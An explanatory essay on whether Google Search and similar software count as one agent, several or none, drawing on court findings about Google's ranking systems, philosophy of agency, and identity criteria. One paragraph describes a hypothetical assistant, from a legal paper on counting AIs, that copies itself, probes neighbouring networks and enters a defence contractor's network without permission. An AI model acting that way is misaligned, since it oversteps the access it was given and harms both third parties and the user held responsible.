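# Whether search engines and other complex software systems are individual agents

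## The question and the terms it needs

A search engine is a software system that collects pages from the web, keeps an index of them and returns a ranked list in answer to a query. Different teams build the many parts of Google Search, yet people speak of it as a single thing that finds, ranks and decides. Computer scientists and philosophers use the word "agent" for a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. People and dogs are agents, and most researchers would add robots. Whether a search engine is one agent, several or none is an open question, and the same question applies to recommender systems, voice assistants and chatbots that call on other programs.

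A woman in Chicago searches for "flights to Paris", and the top of the results page is about Paris, Texas. "Google thinks I want Paris, Texas," she says. Everyone knows what she means, but it is hard to say who or what did the thinking. Perhaps it was a ranking model, a program that learns from past data how to score each page for each query. Perhaps it was the whole system, from the programs that fetch pages to the AI-written summary that now often appears above the links. Or perhaps it was the company, whose employees can think, although none of them considered her search.

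Users who do the same task can disagree about whether a chatbot and the company behind it are one entity. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, had them go through a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, and asked them to draw where their data went. Four people treated Gemini and Google as one entity. Nine showed Gemini dealing directly with the hotel service and left Google out. The other eight showed Gemini and Google as separate but connected, with half giving Gemini the main role and half treating it as an interface to Google. With ChatGPT, where another company provided the hotel service, all 21 showed the chatbot acting independently. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that the companies' reputations influenced the answers. But the interviewers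 supplied the prompts, so the disagreement over Gemini can hardly come from people having used different products.

A name does little to settle whether a software system is an individual agent. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of personal AI agents, contrasts "Liv", the name its first author gave their own agent, with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are product names and refer to a service rather than an individual. "Google" is even less specific, because it names a company as well as a service. Much like a brand, the name stays the same while nearly everything it covers changes.

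### Three questions in one

"Is Google Search an agent?" runs together three questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another:

- Is the system an agent at all?
- Is it one agent or many?
- Is it useful to model the system as one agent?

The literature has not settled whether systems like search engines are agents at all. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) rates systems along several dimensions and treats recommendation systems, which are close relatives of search engines, as a boundary case. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four properties of agentic systems: they persist over time, they decide when to act instead of only answering requests, they pursue goals, and they work in open surroundings among tools, people and other agents. The ranking that produced Paris, Texas did nothing until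 the woman typed, but the program that fetches web pages runs day and night without any user asking. One part of a search engine may therefore meet a condition that another part fails, which leaves it unclear whether the whole system meets it.

Some writers do not require a goal. Markham, in *agency and algorithmic identity*, finds "agential force" in Google Search's response whether or not any intention or motive lies behind it. This is a weaker claim than saying that Google Search has agency in the sense used here. A road sign also changes where people go, though it has no goal.

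Counting the agents in a system is a separate difficulty. Boer and Sileno (2018), in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, describe IBM's Watson, the system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Viewers saw one contestant, but inside it a coalition of question-answering agents competed to produce the highest-scoring answer, and the system learned how to pick among their candidates. Boer and Sileno add that Watson was not a decentralised multi-agent system in the strong sense, so even here the count depends on how independent a part must be to qualify as an agent. In what follows, an individual agent is a system that counts as one agent, rather than several or none.

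Usefulness is a different kind of test, because a description can help without being literally true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour as if it were a rational agent. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) accepts that this way of talking sometimes helps to explain and predict an AI system's behaviour, but objects to it when it credits the system with human properties it lacks and so leads people to expect the wrong behaviour. Both can happen in one search. If the woman supposes that Google believes she wants Texas, she will add the word "France", and the results will very probably change. If she also supposes that Google will remember the correction, she may be wrong, since that depends on whether some component stores it and another reads it.

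The questions have different answers in some familiar cases. Rush-hour traffic consists of agents but is not itself an agent in any ordinary sense. Traders find it useful to say that "the market wants lower rates" without believing that the market wants anything.

### Agent, environment and boundary

A thermostat is the usual small example. It reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The room warms, the reading changes and the cycle repeats. A system's environment is everything outside it that it senses or affects, so the thermostat's environment is the room.

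The system boundary is the line someone draws between a system and its environment. A line around just the thermostat on the wall leaves the boiler in the environment, while a line around the whole heating system makes the boiler a component, meaning a part of the system, whether or not that part is an agent. Software has even fewer natural boundaries. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) points out that in a simple learning program it is not always clear which lines of code are the agent and which are its environment. On that account, people draw the boundary around parts that are relatively connected and stable because this helps them describe what is happening. For a search engine, the line could run around the ranking model or around all of Google's software. It could even include the users whose clicks feed the ranking, and some researchers count whole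 online platforms as agents.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for agency: the system has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself does not determine. Goals are the hardest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. To rule such goals out as empty, an observer needs a further principle. One candidate, which they take from Dennett, is to ask whether talk of goals helps explain the system.

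Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is too strong a word for most practical purposes. An engineer looking for the fault behind the Texas results has good reason to draw a small boundary, and a court looking for someone to pay damages has good reason to draw a large one. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose among frames. But they do establish that "Is Google Search an agent?" has no answer until someone specifies the boundary and what would count as a goal.

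### Objectives and sub-agents

An objective is the quantity that a component or system is built or trained to increase. For a ranking model it might be predicted clicks. For the thermostat it is closeness to the temperature that a person sets on the dial.

An airline also takes in information and acts on it when it watches bookings, changes fares and cancels routes. But its parts include people, who are agents on any definition. An agent that is part of a larger system is a sub-agent. The thermostat has no sub-agents, because neither its sensor nor its switch pursues anything. The airline has a sales manager who wants full planes and a safety manager who will ground them, and a phrase such as "the airline wants" has to describe both. This may be why *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), which counts even bacteria as agents, calls companies and nation states more controversial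 examples.

A thermostat is easy to count as one system, but it is hard to say whether it is an agent. A firm plainly contains agents, and the question is whether together they form another one. Both questions arise for a search engine, because its parts are software and it is unclear which of them, if any, are sub-agents.

Some software has sub-agents by design. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) describes a Microsoft system in which an "Orchestrator" agent directs four others, one each for browsing the web, handling files, writing code and using a computer terminal. An orchestrator splits a task, hands the pieces to sub-agents and combines their results. A user who gives the Microsoft system a task gets one result back.

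### Expected utility

Economists and AI researchers often model an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent cannot be sure which outcome will follow from an action, so the model weights each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In the model, the agent chooses the action with the highest total.

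Suppose a component must rank two pages, one about Paris, France, and one about Paris, Texas. The numbers here are invented. The woman wants France with probability 0.6 and Texas with probability 0.4, and she clicks on the first page only if it matches what she wants. A click on the France page is worth 1, a click on the Texas page is worth 2 because readers stay there longer, and no click is worth 0.

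| Action | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Put France first | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| Put Texas first | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 |

The utilities put Texas first, even though the user more probably wants France. "Google thinks I want Paris, Texas" would then be false in the only sense it has under the model. From the results page alone, she cannot tell whether the utilities put Texas first or Texas was simply more probable.

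An objective and a utility function can differ. Engineers choose an objective and train a component on it, whereas an observer can write down a utility function for anything whose choices are consistent enough. That makes a utility function weak evidence of agency. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler discusses the theorem behind the formula, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency maximises the expected value of some utility function. Drexler observes that a system can meet these conditions trivially, by never acting, by valuing all outcomes equally, or by acting only once and so having no chance to be inconsistent. Abel and colleagues cite a related result from machine learning, that a reward of zero for everything is compatible with any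 behaviour. So finding a utility function that fits Google Search would show very little unless an observer could state the function beforehand and it could turn out to be wrong.

### Why the answer matters

The most ordinary reason to ask whether a system is an individual agent is to predict what it will do. People decide what to tell a system, and whether to believe it, partly by what they think it is. In interviews by Wang and colleagues, one man who thought Gemini and Google were the same thing would not give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. Another participant thought Google's data rules were stricter than Gemini's, and his confidence in the company did not extend to the chatbot. At most one of these views can match how the data moves, and a person with the wrong view will misjudge which system to be cautious with.

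Treating a system as a single agent can hide design options. Drexler argues that a set of agents is structurally different from a single agent, because someone dealing with a set can address one member or its competitor. A designer can have one component propose an action and another criticise it, and the client benefits because the two do not cooperate. In the Paris case, an engineer who thinks about what Google wants may look for a wrong goal, when the fault lies in a component that misreads the user's location and could be replaced on its own.

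The number of agents in a system is most disputed when someone has to assign blame. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out a group of cheaper agents to probe nearby networks. Months later the FBI comes to the user's home because one of these AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains. There is no obvious answer, since the assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen. They argue that the law needs to trace each action to a responsible human and to tell the AI agents apart, because penalising the wrong one deters nobody. Other legal scholars, including Jack Balkin, hold that the only real question is how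 to divide rights and duties among human beings.

Search engines look closer to Balkin's case, for now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on search engines and ethics treats moral accountability as a matter for search engine companies, and the obvious company to hold accountable is usually the provider, which builds and runs the system. The count matters more when components belong to different firms, or when they make choices that no employee has reviewed. Components already make such unreviewed choices for nearly every results page, including the one about Texas.

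A judgement about any such system can follow a fixed order. The first step is to list the parts and settle which of them the name refers to. This has to come first because "Google" in the woman's sentence could stand for any of them. The next step is to choose a definition of agent and test whether calling the system an agent predicts anything that a plainer description would miss. If some parts turn out to be agents themselves, the step after that is to work out how they relate to the whole and whether their goals combine into one. The last step is to assign responsibility.

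## Listing the parts of a search engine

A useful list of a search engine's parts records each part's inputs, outputs and objective, whether it learns, and whether it chooses. Here a part learns if new data change how it behaves later. It chooses if it compares several possible outputs and picks the one that scores best on its objective. Most definitions of an agent require more than this.

Google's search engine still crawls pages, indexes them and ranks them, as did the prototype that its founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, described in a 1998 paper. Some of the best public evidence about the parts added since then comes from a lawsuit in which a federal court ruled, in August 2024, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Witnesses explained under oath how Google's ranking works, and much of their testimony appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's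 *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which sets out the remedies. The main source for newer features is Google's own announcements, which advertise products and leave out most of the engineering.

### Crawling and indexing

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links to find more. Its input is a list of addresses, its output is copies of pages, and its objective is to keep the collection broad and up to date. No crawler can fetch everything all the time, so something has to decide which sites to visit, in what order and how often. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* reproduces the court's finding that Google uses data about its users' behaviour to make this decision.

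In *Automated Gathering of Web Information* (2006), Jansen, Mullen and colleagues called crawlers agents, along with programs that pass one query to several search engines and other automatic gatherers. Some of the crawlers they surveyed did more than work through a list. In MySpiders, for example, a population of crawlers learned and evolved to suit the search task. A crawler that looks for pages on a single topic also needs some foresight, because if it always follows the most promising link, it will miss valuable pages that dull pages link to.

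A crawler is choosing if it weighs different routes, but not if it works through a list in an order set by another program. The public evidence does not show how Google divides this work between its crawler and other programs, so its crawler could be doing either.

Calling a program an agent revealed little about its abilities. Jansen and colleagues studied about 900,000 queries that more than 3,000 agents sent to the search engines Excite and AltaVista between 1997 and 2002. The agents' queries were much like human ones and seldom used special operators, although many people had assumed that such programs searched in a more sophisticated way than humans. Some agents did, however, interact with the search engine hundreds of times a second.

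Indexing turns the fetched pages into something like the index at the back of a book, which lists the pages where each word occurs. The objective is fast and complete lookup. Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information* puts the company's index at hundreds of billions of pages. User data help Google decide how to organise the index, but the index itself only stores and returns entries, without favouring one city called Paris over the other.

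Google also keeps a Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the connections between them. Paris, France, and Paris, Texas, would be separate entries. According to the court, the database contains five billion entities and 500 billion connections. Some of the data come in tables, such as the opening hours that shops supply, and some come from ordinary web pages. Thousands of employees and contractors help to process the data. Google uses the database to interpret queries and return facts, but makes little use of clicks to build it.

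### Interpreting the query

When the woman in Chicago types "flights to Paris", Google also records the language, her location and the type of device she is using. Query interpretation combines this information with her words to produce a version of the request with the spelling corrected and the most important terms picked out. Its objective is to capture what the user meant. Google logs these interpretations alongside users' clicks, so its engineers have data to train this component, though the court did not describe how they do so.

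Query interpretation may have to choose between meanings. Jansen and colleagues give the example of a program that adds "weather" to the query "forecast", so that a user who has been looking at weather pages does not get stock forecasts. The program settles the meaning before the search begins, so the later components never receive the alternative. If query interpretation drops France, the results will be about Texas even when every later part works perfectly. If it passes on both readings, the ranking determines the choice.

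### Retrieval and ranking

Retrieval uses the interpreted query to pull a manageable set of candidate pages from the index. The simplest kind looks for pages that contain the same words as the query, so it misses good pages that use different words. Ranking then puts the candidates in order.

RankEmbed, one of Google's AI models, matches texts by meaning. It represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A page headed "Cheap airfares to the French capital" shares almost no words with the query "flights to Paris", but their embeddings should be close. The court found that RankEmbed helped most with "long-tail" queries, unusual searches with few earlier examples for a search engine to draw on.

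RankEmbed gets its objective from its training data. Google trains it on a portion of 70 days of search logs and on human raters' scores for search results. It uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, yet produces better results. It learns in training, and it chooses in the weak sense that it ranks some pages above others. But it affects only the list of results, and what the woman does next can influence it only if her visit is included in later training data.

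Navboost learns in a much simpler way, by recording which web results people click for each query. A witness called it "just a giant table". It covers 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide. Bing, Microsoft's search engine, would need more than 17 years to collect as much data.

Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 people who searched for "flights to Paris" clicked on a page about France, and 100 clicked on one about Texas. Navboost stores this kind of information in a table, and a ranking system can use it to favour the page about France. Navboost learns in the sense that the table changes when people's clicks change, but other components, not Navboost, use the data to compare options and choose among them.

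Ranking components can also serve more than one search engine. The court ordered Google to offer search results to qualifying competitors while they develop their own technology, so a person could read results on a rival's website that Google's components had ranked. The court also ordered Google to share some of the data behind its ranking systems, but not the models.

### The advertising auction

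The same query can start an auction among advertisers, which takes in their bids and produces an order of ads and a price for each click. Google says in *Improving Search with rigorous testing* that advertisers can pay for clearly marked spaces but that nobody can buy a better position among the ordinary results.

In the textbook version, each advertiser names the most it would pay for a click. A separate component predicts how likely the user is to click on each ad. The auction multiplies the two:

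score = bid per click × predicted click rate

The score is the expected value of showing the ad once, with value measured by the bid. Suppose three advertisers want a single ad space above the results for "flights to Paris". The numbers are again invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | $2.00 | 5% | $0.10 |
| Fare-comparison site | $3.00 | 3% | $0.09 |
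| Motel in Paris, Texas | $4.00 | 1% | $0.04 |

The airline wins with the lowest bid. In this version it does not pay its full bid, only the smallest amount that would keep it level with the runner-up:

price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's click rate = $0.09 ÷ 0.05 = $1.80

Google can expect to earn 5% of $1.80, or 9 cents, each time it shows the ad. If the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, the motel would pay $3.00 a click, but so few people would click that Google could expect to earn only 3 cents each time. Google's actual formula also accounts for the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to.

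Now suppose new data raise the predicted click rate for the fare-comparison site from 3% to 4%. Its score becomes 12 cents, and it wins at $2.50 a click, although no advertiser has changed a bid. It is hard to say which part chose the new winner. The new data changed the predictor, but its output was only a number. The auction picked the highest score, but the same numbers would always produce the same winner. The advertisers have their own goals, but they are usually outside the system boundary.

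The auction also meets the low bar for choosing, and it maximises an expected value, as an agent with a utility function would. But two lines of arithmetic describe it completely, and saying that it "wants" the airline to win would add nothing. People can change the arithmetic, and the court ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions so that the company could not raise prices by secretly adjusting them.

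### The results page and the clicks

Page assembly takes in the ranked pages, the winning ads and any special features, and outputs the page the user sees. Besides the usual ten links, it may add images, a map, a panel of facts or a box of related questions. Its objective is a page that users find useful, which Google judges partly by their clicks. For the query "flights to Paris", for example, some component has to determine whether to include a map.

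A language model writes the AI Overview, the summary above the links. Google starts from Gemini, its general-purpose model, and trains it further for search. One of the models involved, MAGIT, helps produce text in the right format. Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", but the court noted that the plaintiffs never established what kind of data this was or how much it mattered. Google does not use click data in the first stage of training Gemini, because it decided that the benefit did not justify doing so. The systems that produce the summary and the links may therefore have been trained on quite different data.

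The woman's response then becomes input. Google can record which link she clicks, how long her cursor rests on another, and how quickly she returns from a page. A dataset called Glue stores this behaviour with her query and the results she saw. It includes the Navboost data and also covers the other features of the results page. If she opens a page about Texas, returns after three seconds and adds "France" to her query, the log contains fairly good evidence that the first results were wrong.

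This resembles the thermostat's cycle, though clicks are a less reliable measurement than temperature. People tend to click on whatever is at the top, so a click partly reflects the search engine's earlier ranking. A component that treated every click as evidence that a page is relevant would keep promoting the same pages. The effect is also spread over many people, since the woman's clicks may mostly change strangers' results.

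No single component completes the cycle from sensing to acting. One program records the click, another stores it, a training process updates a model, and the model ranks pages for another user. The whole search engine could therefore meet the working definition of an agent even if none of these parts does.

### How people change the system

Google's employees also change the software from outside, thousands of times a year. Suppose they suspect that people in Chicago see results for Paris, Texas because the ranking gives too much weight to location. They could write a new version that gives location less weight and then test it in several ways.

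Google might first ask search quality raters to assess a change. It uses more than 10,000 raters around the world, who judge results by a common set of guidelines. In a side-by-side experiment, raters see the old and new results together, say which they prefer and explain why.

A live experiment tests the change on actual users. Google usually turns it on for 0.1% of people at first and compares them with a control group. Google handles billions of searches a day, so even this small share of users should produce millions. Analysts then look at what people clicked, how long they took to click, how many queries they made and how often they gave up. These measures can be ambiguous. More queries could mean that people like the new version, or that they had to search twice to find a flight.

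Engineers, data scientists and product managers review the evidence and decide whether to launch the change. Launches also go through a privacy and legal review. The most recent yearly counts on Google's site appear to be for 2023. The table compares them with the 2016 counts in Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*.

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
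| Search quality tests | 130,336 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 18,015 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | 9,800 | 16,871 |
| Launches | 1,653 | 4,781 |

Google averaged about 13 launches a day in 2023. In 2019, it ran more than 17,000 live experiments and made about 3,600 launches, and it cited the gap between those numbers as evidence that only the best changes get through. By 2023, it was running slightly fewer live experiments and launching about a third more changes. Standards may not have fallen, because one launch can draw on several experiments and another may need no live experiment. But the shift makes the gap weak evidence of selectiveness.

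Search Engine Land's *Inside Google's secret search systems* describes a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, more than 800 of them active in June 2025. Some had reached their fifteenth version. The list is unverified, but it matches Google's own description of constant small changes.

Google says that the raters' scores "do not directly impact ranking" and serve to measure quality. The court, relying on trial testimony, found that the scores help train RankEmbed, which ranks pages. Both can be true if "directly" means that a low score for one page does not push that page down. The scores still affect ranking indirectly, through RankEmbed's training.

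Much of the software's direction comes from the launch process, in which people decide what to measure and whether a change is good enough. If the system includes only software, these goals come from outside it, as the thermostat's setting does. If the system also includes the employees and raters, it contains thousands of agents, whether or not the software is one.

### AI Mode and information agents

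Some of Google's newer features can run without someone typing a query, unlike ranking, the auction and page assembly. Google's *A new era for AI Search* (May 2026) describes several of them.

AI Mode lets people hold a conversation with Search instead of reading a list of links. Google says AI Mode passed one billion monthly users within a year of its debut. Its default model has been Gemini 3.5 Flash since May 2026. AI Mode accepts text, images, files, videos and browser tabs, and keeps the context for follow-up questions. People can also connect their Gmail and photos. Google is adding the ability to write code for an answer, so a question about how a watch works could produce a small simulation. AI Mode can therefore produce a much wider range of outputs than a ranker, though it still mostly responds when someone asks.

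An information agent keeps working after the user has left. The user describes what she wants to know, and the agent watches news sites, blogs, social posts and Google's own data on topics such as shopping and finance, then sends her an update when something relevant changes. *Google Rolls Out AI Mode Information Agents To Ultra Subscribers* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google released these agents in June 2026 to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, in every language and market where AI Mode was available. Google planned to extend them to more people that summer.

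According to gihyo.jp (2026), a Japanese technology site that summarised Google's post on X, the agent splits the question into parts and makes a plan. It works out which changes should trigger an update and which tools it needs, then sends updates with links to the web. The woman in Chicago might ask to hear when a return flight to Paris costs less than $500. The agent could turn that request into separate searches she never typed, covering fares on different dates, airline sales and new routes, and repeat them for weeks.

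The program comes much closer to the working definition of an agent than ranking does, because it senses changes on the web, picks its own searches and pursues a goal that a user gave it. But "agent" is also a product name, and the description comes from the company that sells it. Running day and night is weak evidence of agency, since an ordinary price alert does that too without needing a plan.

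Standing requests of this kind have a long history. In 2006, Jansen and colleagues described programs that searched on their users' behalf, including DubLet, which recommended rental properties from online advertisements. Google's announcement also uses flat-hunting as an example. The new agents would differ in their ability to plan, and only independent tests could show how well they do it.

Other features act on the world beyond the screen. PPC Land (2026) traces them to July 2025, when Google introduced automated calls to local businesses in the United States to ask about prices and availability. In November 2025 Google expanded booking help there for restaurants, events and appointments, using services such as OpenTable and Ticketmaster. Restaurant booking reached the United Kingdom in April 2026. For the bookings in its May 2026 announcement, Google says that Search gathers the options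 and provides links, and the user finishes the booking with the other company. An automated call, however, affects someone outside the system as soon as the phone rings.

In an April 2026 interview with Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described search as a future "agent manager". Search Engine Journal's *What Pichai's Interview Reveals About Google's Search Direction* (2026) explains that he meant a search engine people use to run and complete many tasks at once, rather than to browse results. The article treats this as a vision for the product, since much of it had not yet shipped.

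The phrase leaves open who manages the agents. If Search itself does, it is an orchestrator, and there is a good case for calling it an agent in its own right. If users do, Search is closer to a control panel. The second reading fits Google's May announcement better, since Google says there that users will create, customise and manage their agents. An information agent that splits up a question also does some orchestrating, but Google does not say whether the pieces go to other agents or to ordinary search programs.

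### Sorting the parts

The table below sorts the parts by how much of an agent's work each one does. The plain programs store, count or calculate, and once their rules are briefly described, attributing goals to them explains little more. The borderline cases choose among options, but they do so in a narrow step, on request, or perhaps on another program's schedule. The plausible sub-agents pursue a goal through several steps and can adjust to what they find, if Google's descriptions are accurate. The table omits raters and engineers because they are agents on any definition and count as parts only if the system's boundary includes Google's workforce.

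| Part | Group | Learns? | Chooses? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Plain program | No | No | It stores entries and returns them |
| Knowledge Graph | Plain program | No, though its contents change | No | It is a database that other parts consult |
| Navboost and Glue data | Plain program | Only by adding new records | No | They hold past behaviour for other parts to use |
| Ad click predictor | Plain program | Yes | No | It gives out an estimate and takes no action |
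| Ad auction | Plain program | No | Only by a fixed formula | A few lines of arithmetic describe it fully |
| Crawler | Borderline | Depends on the design | Possibly | It runs without a query, but another part may set its route |
| Query interpretation | Borderline | Probably | Yes, between meanings | It can settle what the user meant, but only for one query |
| RankEmbed | Borderline | Yes, in training | Yes, between pages | It favours some pages over others but does nothing beyond the list |
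| Page assembly | Borderline | Unclear | Yes, between features | It selects what to show, but only after a query |
| AI Overview writer | Borderline | Yes, in training | Yes, between wordings | It composes an answer but does not pursue the matter further |
| AI Mode | Borderline | Yes, in training | Yes, between kinds of answer | It keeps context and can build tools but mostly waits for the user |
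| Information agents | Plausible sub-agent | Unclear | Yes, between searches, triggers and tools | They plan and keep working towards a user's goal |
| Booking and calling features | Plausible sub-agent | Unclear | Probably, between steps of a task | They pursue a user's request and can contact people outside the system |

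## Deciding what the name refers to

The name "Google" does not belong to any one part of the search engine. People use it for four different things.

| Meaning | What it is | A sentence that fits | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand | A name and logo, with their reputation | "Everyone has heard of Google" | People forget the name |
| Product | The search service on offer to the public | "Google is free" | The company withdraws the service |
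| Running system | The programs, data and machines that answer queries at a given time | "Google is slow this morning" | Someone switches it off, or perhaps replaces enough of it |
| Company | An organisation that employs people, owns machines and signs contracts | "Google is hiring" | Its owners dissolve it |

In "Google thinks I want Paris, Texas," the name most likely refers to the running system, since that is what handled the query, whether or not "thinks" is the right verb. It is unlikely to refer to the company, since no employee considered the search, and it can hardly refer to the brand, since a reputation does not process queries. A different verb can change what the name refers to. In "Google wants me to click on ads," it plausibly refers to the company, whose managers do want advertising revenue.

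Speakers often switch between meanings of a name within a sentence. In "Google wants my money, so it put a motel at the top", "Google" refers to the company and "it" refers to the software. This is harmless in conversation but can make an argument invalid. For example, someone might reason that Google signs contracts and is therefore an agent, that Google put Texas first, and that an agent therefore put Texas first. The conclusion does not follow, because the company signs the contracts and the software ranks the pages.

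### One system under several names

A person who leaves Google for another search engine may still get Google's results. Startpage, which promotes itself on privacy, sends its users' searches to Google, according to SEOJuice, a company that sells search-marketing tools. SEOJuice also says that DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Ecosia have relied substantially on Bing. A library guide from the University of Northern Iowa gives the same sources for Startpage and Yahoo. These commercial arrangements can change.

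The engines also differ in how much they share. DuckDuckGo uses Bing's index as a main source, but it also has its own crawler and takes data from niche search engines, as Scientific American's *What Search Engine Should You Use?* explains. It is therefore a partly separate system, while Startpage is closer to another interface to Google's. According to longform.social's *European Search Engines You Probably Don't Use (But Should Know)*, Ecosia's results can come from Bing, Google or a new European index, depending on the user's location and settings. If so, two people who use Ecosia may be relying on competing systems.

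Market-share figures usually group searches by the search engine's name. SEOJuice cites June 2026 figures from StatCounter, which measures web traffic, that give Google 91.27% of worldwide search use, Bing 4.68%, Yahoo 1.28% and DuckDuckGo 0.67%. If every Yahoo and DuckDuckGo search counted as a Bing search, Bing's share would rise to 6.63%. The 4.68% figure understates Bing's role, but 6.63% would overstate it because DuckDuckGo also has other sources.

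Suppose the woman in Chicago repeats her search on Startpage and Texas comes first again. Both searches used Google's ranking system, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first, though she may feel that it does. If France comes first instead, the ranking system may still be the same. Startpage hides who is asking, so Google's software may not have received her location.

### One name for many versions

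Two people can also run the same search on Google and get different results, as the consumer magazine Ethical Consumer points out, but that alone does not mean they used different systems. A thermostat follows the same rule when it heats a cold room and when it leaves a warm one alone. Similarly, a single ranking program can take location and search history as inputs and return results about Texas to one person and about France to another.

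Live experiments are different because they change the rule. If 800 of them ran at once, each on its own random 0.1% of users, about 55% of users would be in at least one. The other 45% would be the largest group using identical software.

Features vary by country too. Google's restaurant booking feature became available in Chicago about five months before London, so during those months "Google can help you book a table" was true in Chicago but not in London. A claim about what Google does is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the feature, the place, the user and the date.

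Conversations make counting harder still, because philosophers disagree about what a person is talking to when she talks to a program such as AI Mode. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses four candidates from the work of the philosopher David Chalmers:

- The model is the abstract function that a program's architecture and learned numbers define.
- A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over a period of time.
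- A virtual instance is the model as it runs in a single conversation, whatever hardware does the work.
- A thread is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

If a million people are each having one conversation with the same model, there is one model but a million virtual instances. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people talk to threads, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He calls them "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that this approach concentrates on the mechanics and neglects the experience of the interaction, but the mechanics are what matter for counting systems. On Chalmers's view, the woman's conversation with AI Mode and her neighbour's would involve two quasi-agents,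 even if both people call them Google.

### What keeps it the same system

Suppose Google renames its search engine "Atlas" tonight and changes nothing else. Or suppose it keeps the name but replaces every ranking model. Whether people are using the same system tomorrow depends on the criterion for sameness. The table applies five possible criteria to both cases.

| Criterion | After the renaming | After the ranker's replacement |
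|---|---|---|
| Same code | Same system | Different system |
| Same data | Same system | Same system, unless the ranker's learned numbers count as data |
| Same function | Same system | Same system, if the new ranker does the same job |
| Continuous control by one provider | Same system | Same system |
| Same name | Different system | Same system |

Requiring identical code is far too strict. At its 2023 pace, Google launches a change about every 110 minutes, so the system the woman used before lunch might no longer exist by mid-afternoon. A looser version requires only that most of the code survives each change. But a series of small changes can eventually replace all of the code, as in the old puzzle of the ship whose planks the sailors replace one at a time until none of the originals is left.

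Data have the same problem. Navboost keeps only 13 months of clicks, so it eventually loses every record it now holds, although more than 99% of its contents should carry over from one day to the next. Sharing data also doesn't make two systems the same, since a competitor that receives Google's search data under the court's order will not become Google.

Function is too loose a test of identity, since Bing also finds and ranks web pages. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a stricter test, under which two AI systems of the same kind are the same system if they are equally trustworthy in the same contexts, regardless of what physically implements them. Under this test, renaming a search engine would not change its identity. Replacing its ranker would preserve its identity only if the new ranker were as reliable as the old one on each kind of query. A ranker that was better on average but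 worse with place names would make it a different system. The drawback is that any real improvement would also make it a different system.

Control by one provider holds in both cases, which makes it useful for legal identity, where it matters who was in charge. But Google also controls Gmail, so control alone cannot distinguish a search engine from an email service. It can also separate things that users would count as the same. If Google sold its search engine, including the servers and staff, users could get identical results the next day from what would be a different system by this criterion.

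Going by the name is the worst way to predict results. Someone who did so would treat Atlas as a new system although every result is the same, and would treat Google as the same system even if the new ranker reversed half its results.

No single criterion serves every purpose. Function and control together are enough to follow a product over the years. To judge whether old evidence still applies, it is better to check whether the system is still as reliable in the same situations. If researchers found that Google Search behaved like an agent, and Google then replaced the ranker, the researchers would have to repeat at least some of their tests.

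The same problem arises on a smaller scale with an information agent. Older AI agents had a fairly clear identity. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that their designers specified which states they could be in and how they could move between them. One common design kept the program's beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores, which the program consulted together whenever it acted.

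Agents built on language models have less clear boundaries. A prompt typically tells the model what the agent is and what to do, and at each step the software adds earlier outputs and perhaps some stored memories to the model's input, according to *Agent Identity Evals* (2025). *Position* (2025) argues that such agents have an "identity crisis", which matters because nobody can govern an agent without specifying what it is and is not.

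Suppose the woman asks an information agent to watch for return flights to Paris under $500, and Google changes the underlying model in the third week. If the agent is the thread, she still has the same one, because the new model takes over the old context. *Where is the Mind?* defends virtual instances as the right unit even when the model changes partway through a conversation, so on that view she has a new agent. But the paper is about minds, and the saved request matters more for her purposes. She has little reason to count two agents unless the new model starts to interpret her request differently.

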